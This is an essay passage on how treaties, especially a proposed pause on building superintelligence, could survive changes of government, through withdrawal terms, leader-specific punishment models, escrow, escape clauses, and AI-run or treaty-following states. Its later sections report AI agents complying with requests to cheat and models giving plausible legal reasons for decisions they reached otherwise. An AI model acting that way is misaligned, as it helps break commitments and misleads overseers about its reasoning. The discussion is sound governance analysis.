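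The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows how successive governments can reinterpret a promise of restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's long-range missiles, including defences not yet built. In 1985 Ronald Reagan's officials announced a new, "broad" reading under which the United States could test space-based defences that earlier governments had considered forbidden. Senators objected that they had approved the treaty on the narrower reading, and Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond it. Bill Clinton's government formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

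George W. Bush, who had campaigned for missile defence, gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later. The treaty allowed withdrawal if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised a country's supreme interests. Finke recounts that Bush cited the danger of missiles from terrorists and rogue states and the changes since the Soviet collapse. Russia called the decision a mistake, but the clause let each party judge its own reasons. Congress had obstructed the Reagan administration's reinterpretation of the treaty by withholding money, but it had no similar means of stopping a president from giving notice.

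The kinds of agreement that are easiest for negotiators to obtain are mostly the easiest to undo. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that most of those who propose limits on AI development want to enforce them by treaty. Others think ratification will be infeasible in the short to medium term, and recommend voluntary codes and standards instead. A new government can abandon a voluntary code without breaking any law.

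### How often states leave

States rarely withdraw from treaties. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements registered with the UN since 1945, and concluded that withdrawal is infrequent but a regular part of treaty practice. A narrower count from the United Nations Treaty Series gives 572 unilateral exits between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications, or one exit for every 130 ratifications.

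Neither count is a good estimate of how long a pause would last. Most treaties cover matters such as postal services or customs forms, where a new government would gain little by leaving. Arms agreements look less secure. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and one on observation flights in 2020. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the ban on anti-personnel mines. They had come to think they might need the mines after Russia, which had never joined the ban, invaded Ukraine, and changes of government at home had little to do with their decision.

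### Withdrawal terms in the draft treaties against superintelligence

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and two of its leading figures published two draft treaties to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is by MIRI's technical governance team.

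The withdrawal terms are nearly identical. The treaty has no end date, and a party may leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must surrender or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, under inspection. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may take "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes.

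These drafts would require a state to give up its dangerous capabilities before withdrawing, whereas an ordinary withdrawal clause lets it keep them all. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the members to hold most of the world's AI hardware, so a member that left with its capabilities intact would be more dangerous than most states that never joined.

Finke recommends only four months' notice because he is worried about a different danger, that an outsider could obtain enough chips to match the leading members and start building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period the outsider could overtake members while they were still bound by the agreement. The agreement he proposes would initially last only five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Any five-year term includes at least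 one American presidential election, so the government that decides on renewal may well not be the one that signed.

A long notice period for withdrawal protects A against B, while a short one protects both against an outsider. If every state capable of building advanced AI had signed, the case for a quick exit would be weak, and Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

The disarmament terms in the MIRI drafts require a departing government to hand over its chips, which it will not willingly do if it is leaving to build superintelligence. Its refusal would still be useful to the other members, because it would be breaching the treaty while still a member, and they could respond months before its exit took effect.

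The drafts' position is more doubtful after a state leaves. Treaties can contain duties that outlast membership. The Energy Charter Treaty, for instance, protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a state leaves. It is less clear that consent to a future military attack can last in the same way, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The drafts rely on self-defence and stretch it to cover pre-emptive action, a reading that many states reject.

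### Delay, public breach and redress

A notice period gives A time to react, so A can accept a longer pause. The period can also outlast the government that gives notice. If leaving the pause took six years and B held elections every four, B's voters would have at least one chance to elect a government that cancelled the notice. The first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in November 2020, less than three months before a government that opposed it took office.

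A notice period works only if the government leaving the treaty respects it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, then suspended it a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it claimed that it had to wait only the one remaining day. Many governments still do not accept that North Korea has left the treaty, but that has not stopped it from acquiring nuclear weapons.

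A treaty also gives other states a common standard for judging B's conduct. If B's "defensive trial" violates a written definition, A can show third countries the text, and they may be more willing to join sanctions. A's complaint would be weaker if B had broken only a political commitment. If B seriously breaches a treaty, A may also lawfully suspend its own compliance, but if the treaty is a pause, doing so would restart the race that both sides had meant to prevent.

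A can also claim redress. Helfer (2010) notes in *Exiting Custom* that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect, so B could not cancel its liability by leaving. But A needs a court that can hear the claim, and international courts generally can do so only if both states consent. Money would also be poor compensation if B had used its breach to dominate A.

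A favourable judgment can achieve little against a strong state. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice for arming rebels and mining its harbours. The United States withdrew from the case and ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In 1986 the judges found that the United States had violated international law and owed reparations. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. Nicaragua sought the reparations until 1991, when a new government, friendlier to the United States, dropped the claim.

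## Giving every possible successor a reason to keep the promise

No court can force a strong state to honour a treaty, so B's new ministers will keep the fifty-year pause only if breaking it would leave them worse off. The penalty for breach has to exceed what any plausible successor would gain, so A has to work out who would bear each penalty.

### Punishing the leader who cheated

When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, President Bill Clinton said that he had no quarrel with its people and was acting against its leaders. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith (2000) worked out what would happen if states acted on such statements and punished a leader instead of a country.

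The paper's model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two states decide in every round whether to cooperate or cheat. In its example, each state gets 3 units when both cooperate and 2 when both cheat. A state that cheats a cooperating partner gets 4, and the partner gets 1. A state always gets more in a single round by cheating, so cooperation depends on how much the states care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, measures this as a number between 0 and 1, which is the value today of one unit received in the next round.

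Suppose the partner punishes the whole state for cheating by never cooperating with it again. By cheating, the state then gains 1 extra unit now and loses 1 unit in every later round. Those losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so the state cooperates only if δ is at least 1/2.

With a leader-specific punishment, the partner refuses to cooperate with a leader who cheated until somebody replaces her. Her citizens can keep her and get 2 units in every round, or give up K units to remove her and get 3 in every round. They remove her if K is no larger than δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 units when δ is 0.9. The leader foresees that by cheating she would gain 1 unit, like everyone else in her state, but lose an office worth, say, 10 units to her in every round. She therefore cooperates whenever δ is at least 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09.

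But both conditions have to hold at once. If δ were as low as 0.09, citizens would remove her only if they lost no more than 0.1 units by doing so. The mechanism works only if citizens are patient or lose almost nothing by changing their leader.

Citizens may even remove a leader for a breach they welcomed. If K is below 1, they do better when she cheats, because they collect the extra unit, dismiss her and resume cooperating. McGillivray and Smith point out that most earlier theories assumed voters would punish broken promises but didn't explain why voters would do so when they often wanted the promise broken.

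Leaders who are easy to remove can therefore promise more. The same two political scientists extended the model in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005) to agreements of varying depth between partners who sometimes misread each other's conduct. They again concluded that such leaders can credibly commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation.

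If either leader is hard to remove, the advantage disappears and a quarrel may last until that leader dies. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah's new government, although Abdullah changed few of his father's policies.

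McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, tested the theory on trade between pairs of countries. Trade stayed fairly constant in democracies whether or not the leader changed, but fell in autocracies after a change of leader. When trade had already dropped well below its historical level, however, a new autocratic leader tended to restore it. Such slumps were less common between two democracies than between other pairs.

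The fall in trade after an autocrat leaves is weak evidence, because a coup can close ports and banks without any foreign government punishing anyone. The recovery after a slump fits the theory better. The result for democracies seems to conflict with Leeds and Mattes's finding that new supporting coalitions changed trade as much in democracies as elsewhere. But McGillivray and Smith looked at changes of leader in general, and many new democratic leaders have much the same backers as their predecessors. Trade could therefore change more when the backers are new, even if the average across all changes of leader is steady.

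### A successor who wins office by promising to cheat

The model assumes that everyone in a state wants the same thing from its foreign relations, and that voters remove a leader who cheats in order to restore cooperation. Suppose instead that voters from the towns that the pause closed down win a majority in B's election, and that they gain nothing from cooperation. They would have no reason to remove a leader who broke the pause, so she would lose nothing by breaking it, as they had elected her to do.

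Foreign punishment might even help her. McGillivray and Smith cite the political scientist Robert Pape, who argues that international anger often raises the standing of autocrats. They reply that public displays of support may only show how hard a punished leader has to work to stay in power, but they accept that most autocrats survive such punishment.

If A promises each new leader a fresh start, B could build the forbidden technology under one leader, dismiss her and ask A to resume cooperation with the next, giving B's voters both the technology and the benefits of the agreement. A could prevent this by resuming cooperation only after B had dismantled what it built. The model also assumes that a dismissed leader never returns, but Donald Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement a second time.

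Leader-specific punishment is therefore useful mainly against the mildest kind of turnover, in which a new leader is tempted to cheat but her supporters still value the agreement. A governing AI that did not care about staying in office would not be deterred by the threat of removal. The punishment also requires later rounds, and there might be none if a single breach would let B dominate A.

### Groups that profit from the agreement

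A can influence a new majority only if some of that majority's own supporters would lose from a breach. Exporters, for example, lobby whichever party is in office to stay in trade agreements, because leaving would close their foreign markets. American military aid gave Egypt's generals a similar interest in peace with Israel.

A could create such interests in B. It might buy goods from factories in towns hurt by the pause, or help pay for a research institute there. The payments would have to last as long as the pause and stop if B broke it, since a town that had already spent a lump sum would have no further reason to defend the agreement. They should also reach people who might support the opposition. If all the money went to regions that voted for the present government, the beneficiaries would lose much of their influence when that government lost office.

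This approach can survive a change in the coalition supporting the government if both the old and new coalitions need the beneficiaries. It survives a change of regime only if the new rulers need them too, as Egypt's new rulers needed the army. It fails when the same people would gain more from the forbidden technology than from the agreement. For example, a town that used to make AI chips may prefer its old industry to any subsidy.

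A could also reduce what B loses by complying. If the pause deprives B's hospitals of AI systems that find new drugs, the two states could pay for safer research methods that do much of the same work. A hostile successor would then have less to gain from ending the pause. This protection doesn't depend on gratitude to A or attachment to the treaty, but it does little to restrain a successor who wants to dominate A.

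Bringing the opposition into the negotiations shows A which terms the next government could live with. It also makes leaving more awkward, because opposition politicians who helped write the agreement can't easily blame it all on their predecessors. Britain's entry into the European Economic Community suggests what can happen when the opposition is left out. A Conservative government joined in 1973 on terms that the Labour opposition objected to. Labour took office in 1974, reopened the talks, won concessions and stayed in. Its complaint had been about the terms as well as membership itself, so negotiators might have resolved some of it before Britain joined.

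Canada's government made little effort of this kind over the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. According to the 2016 draft of a paper by the economists Battaglini and Harstad, the Liberal prime minister Jean Chrétien committed the country to cutting emissions to 6% below their 1990 level without trying to build domestic support. Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006 and largely ignored the target, and Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011. Consultation might not have persuaded Harper, since meeting the target would still have been expensive for the oil industry. Opposition politicians who are consulted can also obstruct an agreement, or demand so much for their support that nobody signs.

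### Agreements made with the next election in mind

A government may prefer its opponents to stay hostile to an agreement. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) explains why a party in office might deliberately sign a treaty that its opponents would break.

In their model, two states agree that one of them will cut its pollution or suffer a sanction. The polluting state has a green party and a brown party, which dislikes the cuts more. In an invented example, the cuts harm the green party by 4 units, the brown party by 10 and the median voter by 6. A party complies if the sanction would harm it more than the cuts. A sanction of 11 would make both parties comply, so the treaty is "strong". A sanction between 4 and 10 produces a "weak" treaty, which only the green party would keep.

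A strong treaty gives voters no reason to prefer either party, since both would comply. A green government can give them a reason to re-elect it by choosing a sanction just under 10. The median voter then expects to lose 6 under the green party, which would make the cuts, and almost 10 under the brown party, which would break the treaty and accept the sanction. A brown government would choose a sanction just over 4, so that the voter loses 6 if the greens win but only a little over 4 if the brown party stays in power.

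Each party improves its electoral chances by leaving the treaty open to breach. If politicians did not care about re-election, they would sign a strong treaty or none at all. The same motive can make a government spend too little on technology that lowers the cost of compliance, because if compliance became cheap enough that both parties would comply, voters could no longer choose between them on that basis.

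Battaglini and Harstad also predict that treaties will be too ambitious, and they see this in the American negotiations over Kyoto. The US delegation first aimed to return emissions to their 1990 level. After Vice-President Al Gore took charge, it accepted a 7% cut that the Senate was very unlikely to approve. One senior official said that Gore, who was planning to run for president in 2000, expected climate policy to win votes. George W. Bush won that election and abandoned plans to ratify the treaty. The account fits the model, but Gore may simply have wanted larger cuts and hoped for a friendlier Senate. Spycher (2024), using a different model in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, finds instead that a green government facing an election often has to moderate its plans.

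B's ministers may therefore want the pause to be fragile even if they intend to keep it. A could test this by proposing a penalty large enough to bind the opposition too. Ministers who expect B to comply have little reason to object to the size of the penalty, unless they fear a false accusation. If they insist on a penalty that would bind only their own party, they may be planning to campaign on the danger that their opponents would break the agreement.

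A foreign government can also influence the contest, because whoever proposes a deal before an election can shape domestic competition through what they offer (Melnick and Smith, 2023, *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*). In *Reelection and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018) explain how voters might respond. In their model, a foreign government pays a domestic one to take part in a joint project, and the domestic government's successor can try to renegotiate the payment. The successor's threat to leave is believable only if it would be better off outside the agreement than under the existing terms.

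Suppose a hostile successor in B regards the pause as a loss of 5 units a year, and A pays B 3. The successor is 2 units worse off inside the agreement, so it can credibly threaten to leave, and A has reason to pay more. If A paid 6, the successor would be 1 unit better off staying, and A could safely refuse to pay more.

Voters understand this too. If the terms are poor and they think A could offer much more, they may elect a hostile government to bargain for them. If the terms are generous, they have more to lose from a government that might abandon the agreement, so they lean toward the party that will keep it. Generous terms therefore make a hostile successor less likely to win, and less likely to leave the agreement if it wins.

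This gives A and a friendly government in B a common interest in a generous deal shortly before an election. An approaching election makes agreement harder when B's government is hostile. That government has reason to refuse good terms, because they would reassure voters enough to choose its milder opponents. In *Reelection and Renegotiation*, these effects arise only because the terms can influence the vote. If they could not, the chance of a new government would not affect whether the two sides reached a deal or how they divided the gains.

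The paper cites research showing that the International Monetary Fund demands milder labour reforms for loans negotiated within six months of an election. Greece illustrates the danger of harsh terms. In 2010 the centre-left PASOK party negotiated a rescue loan with European lenders and the IMF, and it lost 119 seats at the next election, though the severe recession would have hurt any governing party. Syriza, which opposed the loan's conditions, came to power in January 2015 and reopened the talks.

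If A is generous, B's politicians may learn that threats to leave bring in more money, which gives them a reason to keep making them. Margaret Thatcher won a large rebate on Britain's payments to the European Economic Community in 1984, reportedly only after threatening to withhold the whole contribution, and the arrangement lasted two decades. A could set future payments by a fixed formula, although a successor might then demand a new one.

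### Deposits and automatic penalties

The incentives above depend on politics inside B. Escrow depends on those politics much less, because an independent third party holds something valuable that B will lose if it breaks the promise. A new government can't recover the deposit by winning an election or changing the constitution, so the penalty could survive every kind of turnover, including the installation of a new governing AI, though it will deter only a successor that wants the deposit back.

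Patell and Guest discuss three difficulties with such a scheme, starting with when to return the deposit. If B gets its money back on a fixed date, it can break the promise the next day. One solution they suggest is to use computer chips as the deposit and keep them in another country permanently. B could run its ordinary AI work on them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if B broke the promise. Alternatively, the holder could keep the deposit until a set time after B's AI reached some level of ability. That would protect A only for a limited period, but A could use the time to negotiate or catch up.

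Another difficulty is that the deposit has to be worth more than whatever an aggressive successor hopes to gain. The successor may also value it less as the technology advances. If B deposits assets worth 5% of its yearly output, and advanced AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the same assets are worth only 0.5% of its output. Patell and Guest suggest that B could add to the deposit as its economy grows, or deposit things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. But a government close to dominating its rivals might give up even those.

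A dominant state might also take the deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw B attack A, so B would have to attack A and the holder at once, which is harder but not impossible. Trade sanctions and a bad reputation also deter a dominant state less, because they rely on other states having something it still needs.

Holding large assets abroad did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments then froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. No agreement had specified that penalty in advance, so Moscow may not have expected it. A formal escrow would at least remove that uncertainty.

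B could also make the penalty automatic, so that no friendly government could later waive it. The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal worked partly this way. Patell and Guest imagine a stronger version, in which sensors that detect a first strike by a state immediately cut off the power to that state's military data centres, without a vote or a court case.

Because the penalty is fast, a faulty sensor or a forged signal could disable B's defences when B had done nothing wrong. A manual override would reduce that risk, but an aggressive successor might use it to escape the penalty. The successor could also build new data centres outside the system. The agreement could treat this as a breach, but inspectors would have to find the data centres first. Automatic penalties therefore work best for breaches that are easy to detect and hard to fake.

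### Escape clauses

A government that would normally keep the pause might find it unbearable during a crisis. An escape clause lets a party suspend some of its duties for a limited time without leaving the agreement, if it accepts a penalty. Under the World Trade Organization's escape clause, a member may raise tariffs when a surge of imports seriously injures its own producers. The increase can normally last no more than four years, and affected exporting members may eventually retaliate or receive compensation.

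George W. Bush, who had inherited American membership in the World Trade Organization from Clinton, used its safeguard clause in March 2002 to put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The organization ruled that the tariffs broke the clause's conditions, the European Union prepared to retaliate, and Bush removed the tariffs in December 2003. He would probably not have left the organization over steel, so the case is better evidence of how such a clause works than of whether it kept him in.

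The price of suspension has to be lower than the penalty for breach, but high enough that a government uses the clause only in real difficulty. A successor could renew a free suspension forever, and would have no reason to use one that was as expensive as breach. Using the clause also gives A some evidence that the government wants to stay in the agreement, because it has paid to stay when it could have left.

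The treaty banning anti-personnel mines doesn't let members suspend their obligations, so the five countries that gave notice in 2025 had to leave completely. A right to suspend might have kept them in the treaty, although a threat from Russia could last for decades and make the suspension permanent.

In a pause on a decisive technology, the escape clause could cover only duties that can be suspended without lasting harm. For example, B might resume some commercial AI work under inspection, but a one-year exemption from the central ban could be enough for it to dominate A. An escape clause therefore helps when a new coalition finds the pause too expensive, but not when a government wants the forbidden power.

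### An example with two possible successors

Suppose B's next government has a 75% chance of being the Industry Party and a 25% chance of being the Nationalists. The Industry Party represents towns that lost their factories to the pause, and the Nationalists want to dominate A. A will sign only if the chance of a breach is at most 20%. The table gives invented figures for how each party would judge a breach.

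| Effect of a breach | Industry Party | Nationalists |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the technology | +15 | +40 |
| Threat to the leader's office | −8 | 0 |
| Payments that the party's supporters would lose | −4 | −2 |
| Loss of a deposit held abroad | −30 | −30 |
| Total | −27 | +8 |

Without the deposit, both parties would break the promise, the Industry Party for a net gain of 3 units and the Nationalists for a net gain of 38. The deposit restrains the Industry Party, but the Nationalists would still gain 8 units. The threat to the leader's office has no effect on them, because their voters want the breach. The chance of a breach is therefore 25%, and A refuses to sign.

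A could then offer further payments, worth 10 units to the Nationalists' supporters, that would stop if B broke the promise. The Nationalists would now lose 2 units by breaking it. Neither party would break the promise, so A could sign.

Suppose the Industry Party wins and a deep recession raises its gain from a breach to 45 units. Breaking the promise would then bring it a net gain of 3 units. If an escape clause offers relief worth 25 units for a fee of 12, the party gains 13 by using it, so it suspends some duties and stays in the agreement. In an ordinary year the relief might be worth only 5 units, less than the fee, and the party would have no reason to use the clause.

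The arrangement is weakest if B comes close to dominating A. Suppose the deposit is then worth only 10 units to either party, and the other figures are the same as before the recession. The Industry Party would still lose 7 units by breaching, but the Nationalists would gain 18, even with the extra payments. The chance of a breach at the next election would be 25% again, unless B had agreed to increase the deposit as its power grew.

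## The case that an AI-run state would keep its promises longer

Penalties do little to restrain a successor who will soon be strong enough to ignore them. Some writers on advanced AI hope to keep such successors out of power, or to ensure that B's machines would not carry out their orders. An AI system doesn't age, retire or lose elections, so if one made or enforced B's main decisions, the chance of a hostile government might stay low for centuries. Nobody has run a state this way, so the case for it consists of arguments about how engineers could build future systems and a few tests of how well present systems apply the law.

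### Who could still change the promise

People who expect AI to make governments steadier may have any of four arrangements in mind.

| Arrangement | Who makes the decisions | Who can still change the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Human rulers with AI advisers | Human ministers | Any new government, by the usual means |
| Human rulers whose AI agents refuse to breach a treaty | Human ministers, within the treaty | A government that leaves the treaty or replaces the agents |
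| An AI that applies a fixed constitution | Human ministers, within the constitution | Only those whom the constitution allows to amend it, if anyone |
| An AI that rules | The governing AI | The AI itself, whenever its goals favour a change |

In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, imagines AI advisers with very good public records. A minister who ignored them would look as guilty as an executive who invented figures in the accounts. In his example, an adviser tells President Trump during the COVID-19 pandemic that he can improve his chances of re-election by testing and distributing vaccines months earlier. The public benefits because the president's own aim happens to require it. An adviser like this might stop B's new ministers from breaking the pause through a miscalculation, but ministers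 who want to dominate A could also ask it how to do so.

An AI that enforces a fixed constitution would take some choices away from every future government. The research organisation Forethought, in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, describes how leaders might set one up. They would train an AI so that its goal is to enforce the constitution, give it the power to do so, and store copies in several places. As the working version learned from experience, its goal could be checked for changes against a restarted copy of the original. Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, ask them what the US Constitution means, and treat their answer as decisive.

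Politicians could still compete to run B's schools and taxes. But if the constitution contained the pause, winning an election would not be enough to end it. How easily they could end it would depend largely on the rule for amendments. Shulman suggests that automated armed forces should refuse to take part in a coup, that auditors should be able to verify this, and that changing the forces' rules should require broad support, such as a supermajority. If ending the pause required similar support, B could still leave, but a party with a narrow majority could not make that decision alone.

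An AI ruler with fixed goals may still change its policies. If its goal is B's security, it will keep the pause as long as it calculates that the pause makes B more secure. In year thirty, when B's laboratories are ahead, it might calculate that the pause no longer does, even though its values haven't changed. The AI's fixed goals are therefore less useful to A than a permanent promise would be.

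### What AI would remove from politics

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the most detailed argument that AI could keep a state's values constant. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to a restraint commitment. They say much less about whether anyone will build such institutions.

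Past governments have been unstable for reasons that AI might remove. One is that leaders age and die. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. These claims could both be right, because most dictators may fall for other reasons, while in a secure one-party state the leader's death may be the main opportunity for change. An AI system with copies in many places would not die of old age, and an assassin could not kill it.

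Forethought points out that humans might also lock in their values, by living indefinitely or by editing their beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot, for example, could choose never to doubt again. By Sandberg's figures, longer lives alone would do little to stabilize most dictatorships, so editing preferences seems the more important possibility.

Rebellion is another cause of instability. Coups usually need soldiers or police who join in or stand aside. If AI systems with the regime's goals did those jobs, nobody inside the security forces could switch sides, and a revolt from outside would face a far stronger opponent.

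New technologies also change values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues think such changes would stop once people had invented all the major technologies, or earlier if one coalition was so far ahead that no invention could help its rivals catch up.

The threat of foreign attack is harder to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other states defeated it. Only a world government, or something close to one, would end that threat.

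An AI-run state might therefore avoid changes of leader, coalition and regime, and its main form of turnover would then be replacing or retraining the AI.

### How to keep the values intact

Writing preserves only part of what its writers thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. A stored AI system could answer such questions, particularly if its builders had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with it. Along with the treaty's text, B could store a system that understood what the signatories meant by "use" of the forbidden technology.

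Digital storage can be very reliable because a computer can compare copies and correct any that disagree with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, a majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. Modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less duplication.

Calculations can go wrong too. A long computation can be split into parts, with each part run several times on different machines and the most common result passed to the next part. Finnveden and colleagues cite work going back to John von Neumann which shows that the number of runs needed for each part grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Each part of a computation of 10²⁴ operations would need only about twice as many runs as each part of one with 10¹².

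These methods rely on errors being independent. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would keep other copies far away and replace any it lost.

Error correction only ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. A governing AI also has to learn, and learning could change its values even if it made every calculation correctly. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which new experiences can alter. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out that an AI's values would work the same way.

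Finnveden and colleagues' main remedy for drift is to consult the original system. In year thirty, B's governing AI might have to decide whether a "defensive trial" of the forbidden technology counts as using it. B could start a fresh copy of the system as it was on the day of signing, give it the relevant facts, and ask for its judgement. The copy would have had no time to drift, but its answer could depend on how B presented the facts. B could therefore start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, let some advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer. This would be a strong defence against quiet reinterpretation of the promise. Finnveden and colleagues add that frequent resets could wrong the AI systems, if their interests matter morally.

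Majority votes would deal with random drift. B could ask many copies with slightly different experiences to judge a case separately, and adopt the most common answer. If each copy had a 10% chance of having drifted, a majority of eleven would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But here too, that figure holds only if the errors are independent. Copies of one system share its flaws, and an argument that misleads one of them may mislead all eleven.

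Finnveden and colleagues offer a drastic solution for such arguments. The institution could choose a safe but second-best option, train weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument, and avoid it from then on. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy, or in technology as well. That might suit a state whose only concern was a fifty-year ban on one weapon, but it would defeat the purpose of the pause for a party to the long reflection.

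### Solved alignment and uncontested dominance

All this requires engineers to give an AI the goals they intend, which researchers call alignment. Even the narrower problem of making an AI reliably do what its user intends is unsolved, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting about AI agents that refuse illegal orders.

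Finnveden and colleagues think the builders of a lasting institution would face an easier version of the problem. The builders would need only AI of roughly human ability, with values close to their own. They might prefer a small error now to repeated errors as each human generation passed its values to the next. They could also use slow and expensive methods, such as studying every part of a system's reasoning, because a dominant institution could ban faster rival systems.

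They are less certain about alignment and drift than about storage. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of change. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could avoid change by stagnating. Barring an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years.

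For these very long periods they assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which could watch everyone else and stop them from building rival weapons or institutions. B has no such dominance, and its partner A could invade it, sabotage its data centres or overtake its technology. B would also lose the easier version of alignment. If A used faster AI, B could not spend years studying each system without falling behind, and might have to install one that it understood less well.

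A pause that covered AI itself would slow both sides down and so relieve some of this pressure. The stability of B's governing AI would then depend partly on the agreement it was meant to protect.

But B needs far less than a million years. By the earlier calculation, a thousand-year pause requires a yearly risk below about 0.022%, which no human state's record could confirm. Engineers might be able to justify that figure for an AI if they understood the system well and could test it in enough simulated crises. B also wouldn't have to reach it at once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend its stability to centuries.

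### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

Treaty-following AI would leave B's government human and require less of the technology. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose it in *Treaty-Following AI*, which extends law-following AI to agreements between states. The AI agents would carry out a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect AI agents to do a growing share of governments' work, including military planning, intelligence and trade.

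Agents designed only to obey would make promises less reliable than they are now. A government that wants to cheat today needs officials, who may object, leak the plan or fear prosecution if the opposition returns to power. Obedient AI agents would do none of these things. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. If B replaced its officials with such agents, a new leader would face one less obstacle to breaking B's promises.

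A treaty-following agent would restore an obstacle. Suppose that B's new defence minister orders one to arrange the defensive trial. The agent checks the order before accepting it, and later checks the steps it plans to take. It looks for clauses that the trial might breach. If their meaning is unclear, it can consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty, and rank the possible readings. It then estimates the probability that the trial would breach the treaty. If the treaty sets the acceptable risk at 5% and the agent's estimate is 40%, the agent refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative, such as a computer simulation.

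The agent checks whether the trial is lawful and doesn't weigh that against what B would gain or what penalty B would face. A minister who doesn't care about losing a deposit held abroad can ignore that threat, but the agent will still refuse him if the trial is unlawful.

Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored the state's own interests, so A's agents and B's might still read a vague clause differently. They suggest writing much longer and more detailed treaties, which AI agents could search quickly, and letting a tribunal of human judges settle disputed meanings.

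Strict compliance also has drawbacks. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, and that automatic compliance could enforce rules more aggressively than anyone intended. For example, a treaty-following agent might have refused to send Egypt's tanks into Sinai in 2012 without Israel's consent, even if Egypt urgently needed them to fight militants.

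Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that present systems are too unreliable for the job. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The entries received average to superior scores, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. More seriously, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying customary law and give plausible answers, but had not used that method to reach them. If agents can give good legal reasons for decisions they reached in some other way, A cannot rely on their explanations. It might instead test them on many cases until both states found their decisions acceptable.

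#### When a new government wants to leave

Maas and Olasunkanmi leave the rules on withdrawal open and do not discuss changes of government. Their design suggests that if B gave a year's notice of withdrawal, its agents would spend that year still refusing to help build what the treaty bans, because the treaty would remain in force. After that, they would have no treaty to apply and could help build it.

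AI agents that follow treaties could at least prevent a government from cutting a treaty's notice period short. When North Korea claimed in 2003 that it needed only one more day's notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such an agent would have had to judge the claim for itself, and might have kept refusing to breach the treaty for the three months of notice it requires.

B's new government could also install agents without the constraint. If the treaty forbade this, the existing agents would refuse to help, but human engineers might still do it. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having treaty-following systems ensure that later models follow the treaty too. They doubt that most states would grant the access and authority this would require, which would also be dangerous in the hands of a misaligned system. A could check that B's data centres still ran approved models with unaltered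 weights, although B might run others in a data centre that A did not know about.

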